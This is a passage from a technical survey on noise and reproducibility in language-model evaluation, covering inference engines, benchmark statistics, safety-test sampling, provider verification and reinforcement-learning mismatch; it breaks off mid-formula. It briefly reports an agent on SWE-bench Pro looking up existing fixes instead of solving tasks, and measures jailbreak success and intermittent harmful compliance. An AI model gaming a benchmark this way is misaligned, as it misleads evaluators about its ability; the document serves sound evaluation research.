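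Once the prompts and settings match, the remaining differences come from numerical drift, which has causes such as different kernels or splitting a prompt at a different point when the engine reuses cached text. LMDeploy also broke exact ties between tokens according to which thread finished first. Correcting that lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.54 points, and turning off Ollama's cache of earlier prompts raised it by 3.54, a net change of seven questions in each case. On GSM8K, which has nearly seven times as many questions, the same two changes moved the score by less than half a point. None of the numerical causes consistently raised or lowered scores.

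A wrong default setting is easy to correct once someone notices it. Numerical drift is harder to remove, but it behaves like noise, so its effect on the average score shrinks as the number of questions grows. A wrong default shifts the average itself, and adding questions or samples won't correct that. When the researchers sampled at temperature 0.7, the gaps between engines were almost as large as before. Matching settings are therefore as necessary for stable distributions as they are for identical outputs.

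### What published papers record

A reader can correct for an engine's defaults only if the paper names the engine. Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers from five leading machine learning and language conferences between 2023 and 2025. They used a language model to identify 9,018 in which the researchers had run open-weight models themselves, and people checked a random sample of the classifications.

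Three quarters of these 9,018 papers linked to code or a project page. Most of the links led to GitHub, but only 3,860 papers, or 43 percent of the total, had a GitHub repository that listed the software its code needs. Of the 2,257 papers with no link, 820 named their engine in the text. The other 1,437, or 16 percent of the total, neither linked to code nor named an engine.

The researchers conclude that papers rarely document the engine. Their published figures don't show how rarely, because they give the share of papers that name an engine only for those with no code or with an empty or deleted repository. A list of software may also omit version numbers, and it usually won't mention a default such as Ollama's repetition penalty. Even when a paper's code is public, it can lack the setting that changed the paper's score by 11 points.

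### Hosted models at temperature zero

Someone who tests a model through a company's API can't choose the engine. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), Atil, Aykent and colleagues tested five hosted models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They set the temperature to zero, fixed the seed and ran each test ten times. On some tasks, the best and worst of the ten scores were 5 to 15 points apart.

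Such a range arises because a model answers some questions correctly in only some runs. In the ten runs of GPT-4o on 100 college math questions, with five worked examples in the prompt, the model got 44 questions right every time and another 44 right only some of the time. Its median score was 69. It never gave the same text all ten times for any question, and it gave the same final answer all ten times for only half of them. On a simpler task, which asked whether a set of directions leads back to the start, GPT-4o gave the same final answer in every run for 99.6 percent of the questions, but identical wording for only 46 percent.

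Atil and colleagues also report a gap of about 70 points between the best and worst "possible" performance. The best figure is the share of questions that at least one of the ten runs answered correctly, and the worst is the share that all ten answered correctly. For Mixtral-8x7B on college math, the two figures were 75 and 3 percent. This gap is a poor guide to the error in a single score because it isn't a difference between two runs, and more runs can only widen it.

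When the researchers ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its outputs were identical every time. This fits the batch-size explanation but doesn't prove it, because a hosting company may also send requests to different hardware or software.

These models are now old, and newer ones can be much steadier on easy tasks, because a model that nearly always succeeds has little room to vary. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) describes three runs in which GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements. The test cases could differ from run to run, but the success rate stayed close to 96 percent.

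For open models, the choice of hosting company can affect scores more than variation between runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran the GPQA questions on the same models at several hosting companies, averaging four runs for each. Every model's score varied by company. Some companies cut answers short or rejected requests when they were busy, and one did not receive the setting for how long the model should reason. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers, which it normally avoids, so the differences are larger than a careful evaluator would see.

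### Prediction noise and data noise

Even if every group used the same engine and settings, a benchmark score would still be an estimate. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two reasons for its uncertainty. Prediction noise comes from a model answering the same question differently, and data noise comes from the choice of questions. If $A(x,\epsilon)$ is the score on question $x$ with random draws $\epsilon$, the law of total variance gives

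$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{data noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{prediction noise}}$$

Dividing by the number of questions $N$ and taking the square root gives the standard error of the benchmark score.

Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of answering each question correctly in one half of a benchmark and a 10 percent chance in the other half. Its average accuracy is 50 percent. Each chance is 0.4 above or below the average, so the data variance is 0.4², or 0.16. The prediction variance is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, so the total variance is 0.25. With 400 questions, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points.

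Now the evaluator switches to a deterministic engine and one fixed seed. Reruns always agree, so the measured prediction noise is zero. But each question is now either always right or always wrong, which raises the variance between questions to 0.25. The standard error is still 2.5 points, because the total variance for questions scored right or wrong is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average accuracy. This total doesn't depend on how much comes from prediction noise and how much from variance between questions.

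Wang found this trade-off in real scores on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs. At temperature 0.8 most of the noise in comparisons between models was prediction noise, and at 0.2 most of it was data noise, but the total was about the same.

Averaging does reduce the total. With $K$ samples per question, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\text{data variance} + \frac{\text{prediction variance}}{K}\Big)$$

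In the example, taking many samples per question would reduce the standard error from 2.5 to 2.0 points. The remaining error is data noise, which only more questions can reduce. An evaluator can ignore data noise if only performance on those specific questions matters, as in a driving test that draws on a published list. Most benchmarks, however, are meant to measure an ability that extends beyond their questions.

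### A paired comparison

Data noise matters less when two models answer the same questions, because similar models tend to do badly on the same ones. The evaluator can calculate the difference between the two models' scores on each question, then the variance of those differences.

HumanEval, for example, has 164 programming problems. Suppose model A alone solves 20 of them, model B alone solves 30, and both get the same result on each of the others. B leads by 10 problems, or 6.1 percentage points. Only the 50 problems on which the models differ add to the noise, so the standard error is about $\sqrt{50}/164$, or 4.3 percentage points. The lead is 1.4 standard errors, less than the 1.96 that researchers usually require.

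Wang calculates how far apart two typical models with about 50 percent accuracy must score on HumanEval for the difference to be statistically significant.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the two scores as unrelated | 6 points | 11 points |
| The same, with averaging over many samples | 4 points | 8 points |
| Compare question by question | 4 points | 8 points |
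| Question by question, with averaging | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Averaging helps so much in the last row because pairing has already removed most of the data noise. On MATH500, the data part of the standard error was typically less than half the prediction part when he compared different models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, it was about a sixth of the prediction part. The SWE-bench figure comes from two training runs that started from the same model, so data noise would probably be larger for unrelated models.

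Using the same random draws for both models, as in coupled generation, also reduces the prediction noise in a comparison. Wang calls fixing the seed "brittle" because it works only on exactly the same model, but Benz and colleagues needed far fewer samples when they used shared draws to compare versions of one model.

Averaging over enough samples can make a difference of a tenth of a point on a fixed set of questions statistically significant, even though nobody would notice it in use. The evaluator still has to decide how large a difference matters.

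### The share that comes from rounding

With greedy decoding on an ordinary text benchmark, rounding is the only source of prediction noise. A model with 80 percent accuracy on 500 questions has a total standard error of 1.8 points. If its score varies between setups by one point, as the Qwen reasoning model's did on MATH500 in BF16, rounding accounts for about 31 percent of the variance. Eliminating rounding differences would make reruns agree, but the standard error would remain 1.8 points because chance would still determine the model's answers to questions where its options were nearly tied.

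Random sampling already produces prediction noise, and the evidence that rounding adds to it is weak. Yuan and colleagues repeated their AIME'24 test at temperature 0.7 on six setups. When they averaged 16 runs per setup, the Qwen reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation across setups of 1.72 points in BF16 and 1.18 in FP32. With 64 runs, BF16 had the smaller deviation, at 0.37 points compared with 0.74 in FP32. They attribute the reversal to the small number of questions.

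Sampling noise would produce figures of about this size. In Wang's statistical model, which fits most of his benchmarks well, a language model's chance of success varies across questions according to a Beta distribution with parameters $p$ and $1-p$, where $p$ is its average accuracy. This puts the chance near 0 or 1 for most questions and makes the prediction variance $p(1-p)/2$. The average score of a language model that is right half the time on 30 questions should then have a standard error of 1.6 points over 16 runs and 0.8 points over 64.

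On MATH500, all four models varied less across setups in FP32 than in BF16, probably because the runs reused their seeds. With the same seeds, FP32 would reproduce most of the same answers on every setup. In BF16, rounding differences can flip a token, and the rest of the answer then becomes a new sample, roughly as if the seed had changed. Yuan and colleagues recommend taking more samples when using BF16, which is good advice in any format.

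*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest test of whether temperature zero makes agents more repeatable. The researchers ran three open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified with two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and instructions. Each combination attempted all 500 problems ten times at its recommended temperature and ten times at zero, making 60,000 attempts in total. The table gives the standard deviation of the score over ten runs, in percentage points.

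| Model | nano-agent, sampled | nano-agent, zero | R2E-Gym, sampled | R2E-Gym, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Temperature zero never reduced the variation. Ten runs are too few to show that temperature zero increased the variation, since each of these figures could easily be off by a quarter. The highest and lowest scores in ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so an improvement of 2 or 3 points in a single run could be luck.

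Greedy decoding also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score. The model solved 31.4 percent of the problems at temperature 1 with the simpler scaffold and only 20.4 percent at temperature zero, and its scores at temperature zero were still not repeatable.

The attempts usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Rounding can cause this, as can a tool that responds more slowly or returns a different result. Bjarnason and colleagues did not separate the effects of rounding from those of tools, so their temperature-zero figures are an upper limit on the variation a deterministic engine could remove. They recommend running each problem several times and calculating beforehand how many runs are needed to detect the expected difference.

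The range of 2.2 to 6.0 points applies to these models and this benchmark. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against treating it as a universal constant and advises teams to measure the spread on their own tests.

### Agents and their environments

Tests suggest that agents' results vary mostly on tasks near the limit of their ability. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of a coding agent built on the open-weight model GLM-5.1, all with the same configuration. The overall score was steady (mean 67.3 out of 100, standard deviation 0.94), but results on 16 of the 32 test cases changed from run to run. The agent passed 15 of the others every time and failed one every time. A steady average can therefore hide an agent's unreliability on half its tasks.

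Scores can vary more between runs on long tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), where agents do office work in real business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one task in its first run and 0.10 in its third. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Claude Opus and Qwen had the same best score on that task, so a table of best results would have made them look equally good.

An agent's score also depends on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks a model completes through a command line. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic had been treating these amounts as strict limits and shutting down any task that exceeded them, even for a moment. Anthropic's scores did not match the official leaderboard, which uses a more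 lenient system.

The company then ran one Claude model with six levels of resources, from the strict limit to no limit. The model's success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strict limit, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1 percent of the time.

Two effects produced this gain. Up to three times the recommended resources, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8 to 2.1 percent of attempts, but the success rate hardly changed, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, infrastructure failures fell by only another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4 points because the agent could now use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-analysis packages, which works with generous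 limits but runs out of memory with tight ones. Other models write the calculation from scratch and succeed either way.

The memory limit therefore affects which abilities the benchmark measures, and it can favour one model over another. Two laboratories with different limits would be giving their models different tests, even if both used deterministic engines. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points on agent leaderboards unless the setups are known to match. It has also noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, perhaps because the API responds more slowly when it is busy, but it has not measured this.

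The choice of scaffold can affect a benchmark score more than the hardware setup does. According to Epoch AI, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percent and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 percent. Splitting a model across GPUs differently, which changes only the rounding, had a small but measurable effect.

Internet access can matter just as much. Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own models, examined successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. In 63 percent of them, the agent had looked up the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor hid the projects' later history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and that of Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. Cursor has a commercial interest in such comparisons, but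 its own model's score fell more than Opus's.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. If a task's tests reject a correct solution, a deterministic engine will reproduce the wrong result on every run, and averaging over more attempts won't correct it. Someone has to read the task and repair or remove it.

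## Do safety tests need exact reruns or many samples?

Safety tests check whether a model does things it should not, such as helping with a dangerous request. When a tester finds a harmful answer, the developer will want to know whether anyone can reproduce it and how often the model would give it in ordinary use. An exact rerun on a deterministic engine shows whether the answer can be reproduced, but estimating how often it occurs requires many samples with different random draws.

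Exact reruns are easy to confuse with repeated sampling because both send the same prompt again, but an exact rerun doesn't measure how often the model gives a harmful answer. A deterministic server with the recorded seed will repeat that answer every time, even if the model gives it only once in 1,000 samples.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

The pass@k formula also applies to failures. If each independent sample fails with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ samples is $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this is 63 percent, so the tester has a 37 percent chance of seeing no failures. It takes about 3,000 samples to reduce that chance to 5 percent.

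The same calculation shows how much a clean test proves. After $n$ samples without a failure, the tester can ask how high the failure rate could be before a clean result became very unlikely, with a probability of only 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. After 1,000 clean samples, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3 percent. At that rate, a service that received a million such requests a day would give 3,000 harmful answers a day. A tester would need about 3 million clean samples to show that the rate is below one in a million.

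The bound applies only to what the tester sampled, so 1,000 samples of one prompt bound the failure rate for that prompt. Bounding the average rate across prompts of that kind requires sampling many of them. Suppose 1 prompt in 100 always causes a failure and the rest never do. A tester who samples one prompt 1,000 times will probably find no failures, but one who samples 1,000 prompts once each will find about 10. The second tester would also find about 10 if every prompt caused a failure 1 percent of the time, and would need to sample the same prompts repeatedly to tell these cases apart.

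As with pass rates, the tester can take these samples on a deterministic engine by using a new seed each time.

### Three completions in ten attempts

Small samples also leave a lot of uncertainty when the behaviour is common. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a model had completed a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing hacking skills, in 3 of 10 attempts. The estimated success rate is 30 percent, but other rates could easily have produced the same result.

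One standard way to find the range is the Wilson interval. It includes every rate $p$ for which the observed share $\hat{p}$ is within 1.96 standard errors:

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $\hat{p} = 0.3$ and $n = 10$, this gives an interval from about 11 to 60 percent. With 30 completions in 100 attempts, the interval would be 22 to 40 percent. If another model completed the same range in 6 of 10 attempts, its lead would be only about 1.3 standard errors, too little to show that it was better at hacking.

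The uncertainty matters less for some decisions. Three completions are enough to show that the model can do the task, which may be what a government most wants to know. Even at a success rate of 11 percent, someone making ten independent attempts would have about a 69 percent chance of at least one success. An exact rerun of a successful attempt would help investigators see how the model did the task but would not narrow the interval.

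### Refusals that change between runs

Safety benchmarks often send each harmful request once and record whether the model refuses. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) examined how reliable that single answer is by sending 876 harmful requests from two public collections to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 answers. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, classified each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

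The table gives the share of requests, in percent, for which the five answers at one temperature did not all receive the same label.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

The average rises from 7.8 percent at temperature zero to 19.4 percent at temperature 1. A deterministic engine could remove only the variation at temperature zero, except for the part that came from the judge. Llama gave five identical greedy answers to 73 percent of the requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 18 percent. The judge, which Larsen had left at its default temperature of 1, labelled identical answers differently for 9 of the 154 requests that Qwen 2.5 answered identically each time. A fully repeatable safety test therefore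 needs a repeatable judge as well as a repeatable model.

Larsen also calculated how often a single Llama answer had the same label as the majority of the five, this time with a larger Llama model as the judge. One answer matched the majority for 98.7 percent of requests at temperature zero, 92.8 percent at 0.7 and 90.3 percent at 1. When he pooled all 20 answers across temperatures, one answer matched the majority 92.5 percent of the time. He recommends one sample for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

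This advice suits a tester who wants to know how a model usually responds. It's less suitable for finding failures, because a majority label hides them. If a model refuses a dangerous request four times and complies once, the majority label is a refusal and a single refusal counts as an accurate result, even though a 20 percent chance of compliance is a serious problem. The 98.7 percent figure also doesn't predict behaviour at higher temperatures. Most of Llama's greedy answers are identical, so they would agree just as well if the model complied in half of its sampled answers.

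Larsen's other results show why the minority answers matter. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, the model complied fully at least once in 20 answers. For each of these, he calculated how many times a user would have to ask, on average, to get full compliance, and the median was two. The median leaves out most requests with very low compliance rates. At a rate of 1 percent, a model has an 82 percent chance of never complying in 20 answers, but a user who kept asking would succeed after 100 attempts on average.

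Stable labels also don't show that a model is safe, because a model that complied with every request would have perfectly stable labels. Of the four models, Gemma had the most stable labels but refused the fewest requests (78.5 percent), while Qwen 3 changed its answers more often and refused 92.5 percent.

Much of the instability came from requests where the harm is debatable. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. By that standard, 89 percent of the 112 requests about copyrighted text were unstable, compared with 22 percent of the requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Having a separate label for partial compliance also added to the variation. Across all temperatures, an average of 24.9 percent of requests received more than one label, but this fell to 11.4 percent when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal. The results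 are a good reason to repeat safety tests, but the 24.9 percent average doesn't show how often answers to the most dangerous requests vary.

### Up to 100 samples per prompt

Five seeds per temperature are too few to estimate the failure rate for a single prompt. Broadwater (2026) took more samples in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, which tested GPT-4o and three smaller open-weight models on about 225 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark organised by type of risk. Broadwater first imitated an ordinary benchmark by taking three samples per prompt at temperature zero, then took 100 samples per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

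In the short test, 82 percent of model-prompt combinations showed no failures. The longer test found occasional failures on some prompts that had looked safe, and models with similar benchmark scores had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two. For most prompts, the estimated rate stabilized after about 20 to 50 samples.

Broadwater concludes that short tests systematically underestimate risk. They do underestimate the number of prompts that can fail, because a prompt that fails 5 percent of the time has an 86 percent chance of getting through three samples without a failure. But using only three samples per prompt makes the measured average failure rate noisier, not systematically lower. The short test also revealed some differences between the models. Three of them failed in about 7 to 11 percent of samples, and the fourth failed in 32 percent.

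Twenty to 50 samples are enough only for fairly common failures. If a model fails on a prompt 5 percent of the time, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is still 3 percentage points after 50 samples. If it fails 0.1 percent of the time, 50 samples will contain no failures 95 percent of the time.

Broadwater also measured how temperature affects the failure rate, using 100 samples per prompt from one small model, Gemma 3N E4B. The model failed in 5.5 percent of samples at temperature zero, 6.8 percent at 0.7 and 7.6 percent at 1. Broadwater treats the failures at temperature zero as evidence of random behaviour, but a prompt that fails every time would also raise the failure rate there. The small increase with temperature suggests that, for this model and these prompts, greedy decoding gives a low but reasonable estimate of the average failure rate.

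### What a greedy test can miss

Joshi and colleagues are much more critical of greedy safety tests. If a model gives harmful answers to a prompt 1 percent of the time, a user who draws 16 samples has about a 15 percent chance of getting at least one. If the greedy answer to that prompt is harmless, a test that uses only this answer records a risk of zero. Joshi and colleagues call this "concealed risk".

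They illustrate this with figures for seven models on a mixture of safety benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of prompts that led to a harmful answer under greedy decoding, and the percentage that did so in at least one of eight samples.

| Model | Greedy answer | Any of eight samples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| Vicuna-7B | 52 | 70 | 18 |
| Mistral-7B | 30 | 55 | 25 |
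| Gemma-2-9B | 19 | 45 | 26 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 13 | 40 | 27 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6 | 32 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3 | 28 | 25 |

The caption attributes the pattern to "our simulations", so these figures, like the paper's reasoning results, can't count as measurements. They also conflict with another caption, which gives failure rates of 10 to 30 percent for many models with 16 or 32 samples. In the table, six of the seven models are already above 30 percent with eight samples.

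Even if the figures were real, they would support only part of the argument. Joshi and colleagues claim that greedy tests become more misleading as models become more capable, because the hidden share of the risk rises from 20 percent for Phi-2 to 89 percent for DeepSeek. But the hidden risk is almost the same for the last five models, at 25 to 27 points, and its share rises because the visible risk falls. The comparison also changes both the temperature and the number of answers. Eight answers will usually include more failures than one, and a column for a single sampled answer would have separated the two effects.

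The arithmetic is still correct, and it gives testers a good reason to use the same settings as real users. If a service samples its answers and lets users regenerate them, a greedy test can miss failures that users will see. If the service uses greedy decoding on a deterministic engine, a prompt that gets a harmless answer once will get the same answer every time, so a greedy test of that prompt is accurate. The disadvantage, as Joshi and colleagues note, is that any prompt that produces a harmful answer will produce it reliably.

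### Failures too rare to wait for

Some failures are too rare for any of these tests to find but would still happen regularly in a service that handles billions of requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict these failures from tests with far fewer queries. Each query has an elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. The highest elicitation probability in a set tends to rise with the number of queries, because a larger set is more likely to include an especially bad one. The researchers found that it rises predictably, so they can estimate the highest probability in a set too large to test.

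The forecasts covered behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power, and held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the test used. This method takes far fewer samples than the rule of three, which requires 1,000 times as many samples to lower the bound by a factor of 1,000. But it relies on the extra assumption that queries in real use resemble those in the test, and users may think of requests that the testers did not.

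Developers also need examples of rare failures to study. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 transcripts, then with ordinary sampling a person or program has to check about 100,000 transcripts to find each example. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests whether developers can instead build a second sampler that misbehaves much more often. The second sampler's failures should still resemble the ones the original model would be likely to produce. The benchmark uses behaviours that a simple text pattern can detect, such as swearing or switching to another language.

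Counting the second sampler's failures would greatly overstate the original model's failure rate. In principle, a tester could correct the count with the importance ratio, as teams do in reinforcement learning. Suppose the original model fails with probability 0.001 and the second sampler with probability 0.5. The failing transcripts have an average ratio of 0.002, so weighting each failure by its ratio gives the correct rate, $0.5 \times 0.002 = 0.001$. However, long transcripts would make the ratios unstable, as they do in training.

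### Testing on one engine and deploying on another

More samples make an estimate more precise, but only for the system that produced them. Pape and colleagues, who found large gaps between engines on math and science questions, also ran two of their models on JailbreakBench, which measures how often adversarial prompts get a model to produce harmful content. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, changing only the engine moved the success rate of these prompts by 8.9 percentage points. The rate with vLLM was about 52 percent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was low on every engine, and was 2 percent with vLLM.

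A company could therefore test a model with a standard research library, deploy it on a faster engine, and give its users a less safe model than the one it tested. Pape and colleagues call this a "deployment gap". They traced the causes of engine differences only on the math and science benchmarks, where the largest differences came from default settings such as an extra marker before the prompt. The 8.9-point gap may have a similar cause. If so, matching the settings would remove most of it, but the mismatch would affect every user until someone noticed it.

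To find the problem, the tester has to run the test on the deployed system, or at least on the same engine with the same version, number format and settings. An exact rerun or a larger sample on the test machine would not reveal it. Pape and colleagues also cite security research on hidden behaviours that appear only on particular hardware or software, which a test on a different setup could miss.

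Outsiders often don't know which setup they are testing. Pape and colleagues counted 200 inference engines and services in January 2026. Of these, 51 were hosted platforms with proprietary code, and 28 were routers, which pass each request to one of several providers. A tester who uses a router may be averaging results from several setups without realising it.

For self-hosted models, they recommend publishing most of what an exact rerun requires, from the weights to the decoding settings. Testers of hosted models should record the provider, the model's exact name, the date and any system fingerprint, and repeat important tests because the service may change. If they use a router, they should also record which provider handled each request and whether the router retried any. These records would let someone else run a similar test even when an exact rerun is impossible.

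### Checking which model a provider ran

Records help only if the provider ran what it claims to have run. A provider can use a compressed version of a model to save money, or misconfigure the model by accident. Karvonen and colleagues mention an evaluation of companies that host Kimi K2, an open-weight model. Some companies scored only 61 to 72 percent for similarity to a reference version on a rough measure of tool use. Safety results for the reference version might not apply to the versions those companies' customers use.

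The simplest check is to run the same prompt on a trusted copy of the model and compare the two texts, but numerical noise can make them differ even when both runs use the same model. Cryptographic proofs would be conclusive, but they are far too slow. For one 13-billion-parameter model, a proof took 803 seconds for each pass through the model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

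The method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, Token-DiFR, allows for small numerical differences. The provider and the verifier first agree on a seed. When the answer arrives, the verifier feeds the prompt and the whole answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which is faster than generating the answer again. The seed gives the verifier the same random noise that the provider should have used. At each position, the verifier works out which token should have won and compares its total with that of the token the provider returned:

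$$\delta = (a_v + T g_v) - (a_c + T g_c)$$

Here $a$ is a token's logit, $g$ is its noise and $T$ is the temperature. The subscript $v$ marks the verifier's token, and $c$ marks the token the provider claims to have sampled.

In the earlier example with three tokens, log probability plus noise came to −0.88, 0.30 and −1.24. If the provider returns the second token, $\delta$ is zero. If it returns the first, $\delta$ is 1.18, far more than rounding would normally cause. An honest provider sometimes returns a different token when two totals are nearly tied, but then $\delta$ is close to zero. The verifier limits the influence of extreme values, averages $\delta$ over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from runs known to be honest.

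Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models with up to 30 billion parameters. After 300 tokens, they could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. Detecting that only the model's cache was stored in 8 bits typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With such small changes, more than 95 percent of the tokens often still match, so most of the answer contains no evidence of the change.

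Numerical noise also limits what the verifier can detect. When the honest runs came from a mix of GPU types and setups, the standard version of the test could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 for the largest model, a mixture-of-experts model. When the provider and verifier used the same setup, the test could distinguish them after a few thousand tokens. If both also used batch-invariant kernels, the verifier could require every token to match. Determinism would make these checks simpler and more sensitive, but they already detect large deviations without it.

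If the provider won't share a seed, the verifier can check how probable the returned tokens are under the trusted model. Without the seed, detecting some changes, such as compression, takes about five to ten times as many samples, and a dishonest provider can defeat the check by adjusting the temperature. The verifier can also send requests at temperature zero, where there is no random noise to match. Karvonen and colleagues tried this with companies that host Llama 3.1 8B. All of these checks require a trusted copy of the weights, so an outsider can check an open-weight model but would need the developer's cooperation to check a closed one.

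The same method could often help confirm that a reported failure is genuine, even when an auditor can't reproduce it exactly. Given the harmful answer and its prompt, seed and settings, an auditor with access to the weights could feed the text through the model and check whether each token is the one the model should have chosen. Each check uses the original text up to that point, so a flipped near-tie doesn't affect later checks, whereas in an ordinary rerun it would change the rest of the answer. A long invented answer would match far less often than the 98 percent typical of honest runs.

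## Does reinforcement learning need exact agreement between sampler and trainer?

A reinforcement learning experiment from Thinking Machines Lab's work on batch-invariant kernels supports both sides. The lab trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems in three ways, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. With no correction for the mismatch between sampler and trainer, the reward collapsed partway through, and the loss spiked at around step 318. Training went smoothly with importance weighting, and also without it when the sampler and trainer matched bit for bit.

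The lab measured the gap between the two systems by their KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the sampler gives token $v$ the probability $q(v)$ and the trainer gives it $p(v)$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_v q(v)\,\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

The divergence, measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, is zero only if the sampler and trainer agree on every token. If the sampler gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the trainer gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.02 nats. In the run with importance weighting it stayed near 0.001, which for two tokens would mean that the sampler gave one token a probability of about 0.522 and the trainer gave it 0.5. In the uncorrected run the divergence rose sharply at about the time the reward crashed, and in the exact run it was always zero.

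A sceptic can object that these are three single runs and that training can fail for many reasons. A company that wants to promote determinism might also choose its most dramatic curve. Rounding errors are tiny and seem as likely to raise a token's probability as to lower it, so over millions of tokens they should average out.

One reason the errors might not average out is that drift can accumulate when a model learns from a slightly inaccurate copy of itself. Marek and Ryabinin demonstrated this drift, but with deliberately large mismatches. To find out what an ordinary mismatch does, researchers have to remove it and change nothing else.

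### Removing only the mismatch

Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*. They built VeXact, a sampler that uses batch-invariant kernels and the same model code as the trainer, so the two compute identical probabilities. They then trained the same models with VeXact and with an ordinary vLLM sampler.

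The experiments began with REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, which uses each batch of responses for a single update. GRPO and related methods also limit how far each token's probability can move, which could hide or distort the effect of the mismatch between sampler and trainer.

With the ordinary sampler, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B improved for about 280 steps and then got worse. Its average reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 on the training problems and from 0.293 to 0.067 on AIME 2024 competition problems. The exact run, which used VeXact, kept improving and reached 0.753 on the training problems and 0.534 on AIME 2024. A 1.7-billion-parameter dense model (one without separate experts) was also much more stable with VeXact.

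Although the average mismatch in these experiments was small, the largest difference in log probability within a batch could come close to 1 during training of the 1.7-billion-parameter model. A difference of 1 means that one system gave a token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison with GRPO, using three random seeds, a second set of training problems and a small Llama model. The exact runs were more stable each time, so the results are unlikely to be luck. However, the repeats all used small models, so the most dramatic result, for the 30-billion-parameter model, rests on one pair of runs. All the tasks were mathematical. The ordinary REINFORCE runs also had no correction for the mismatch, so they show only what can happen when a team ignores it.

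### Two ways to get the old probabilities

GRPO usually makes several updates from each batch, and Zhong and colleagues made four. After the first update, the trainer's policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. GRPO therefore divides each token's current probability by its old one, from before the batch, and uses this ratio $r$ in the objective

$$\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

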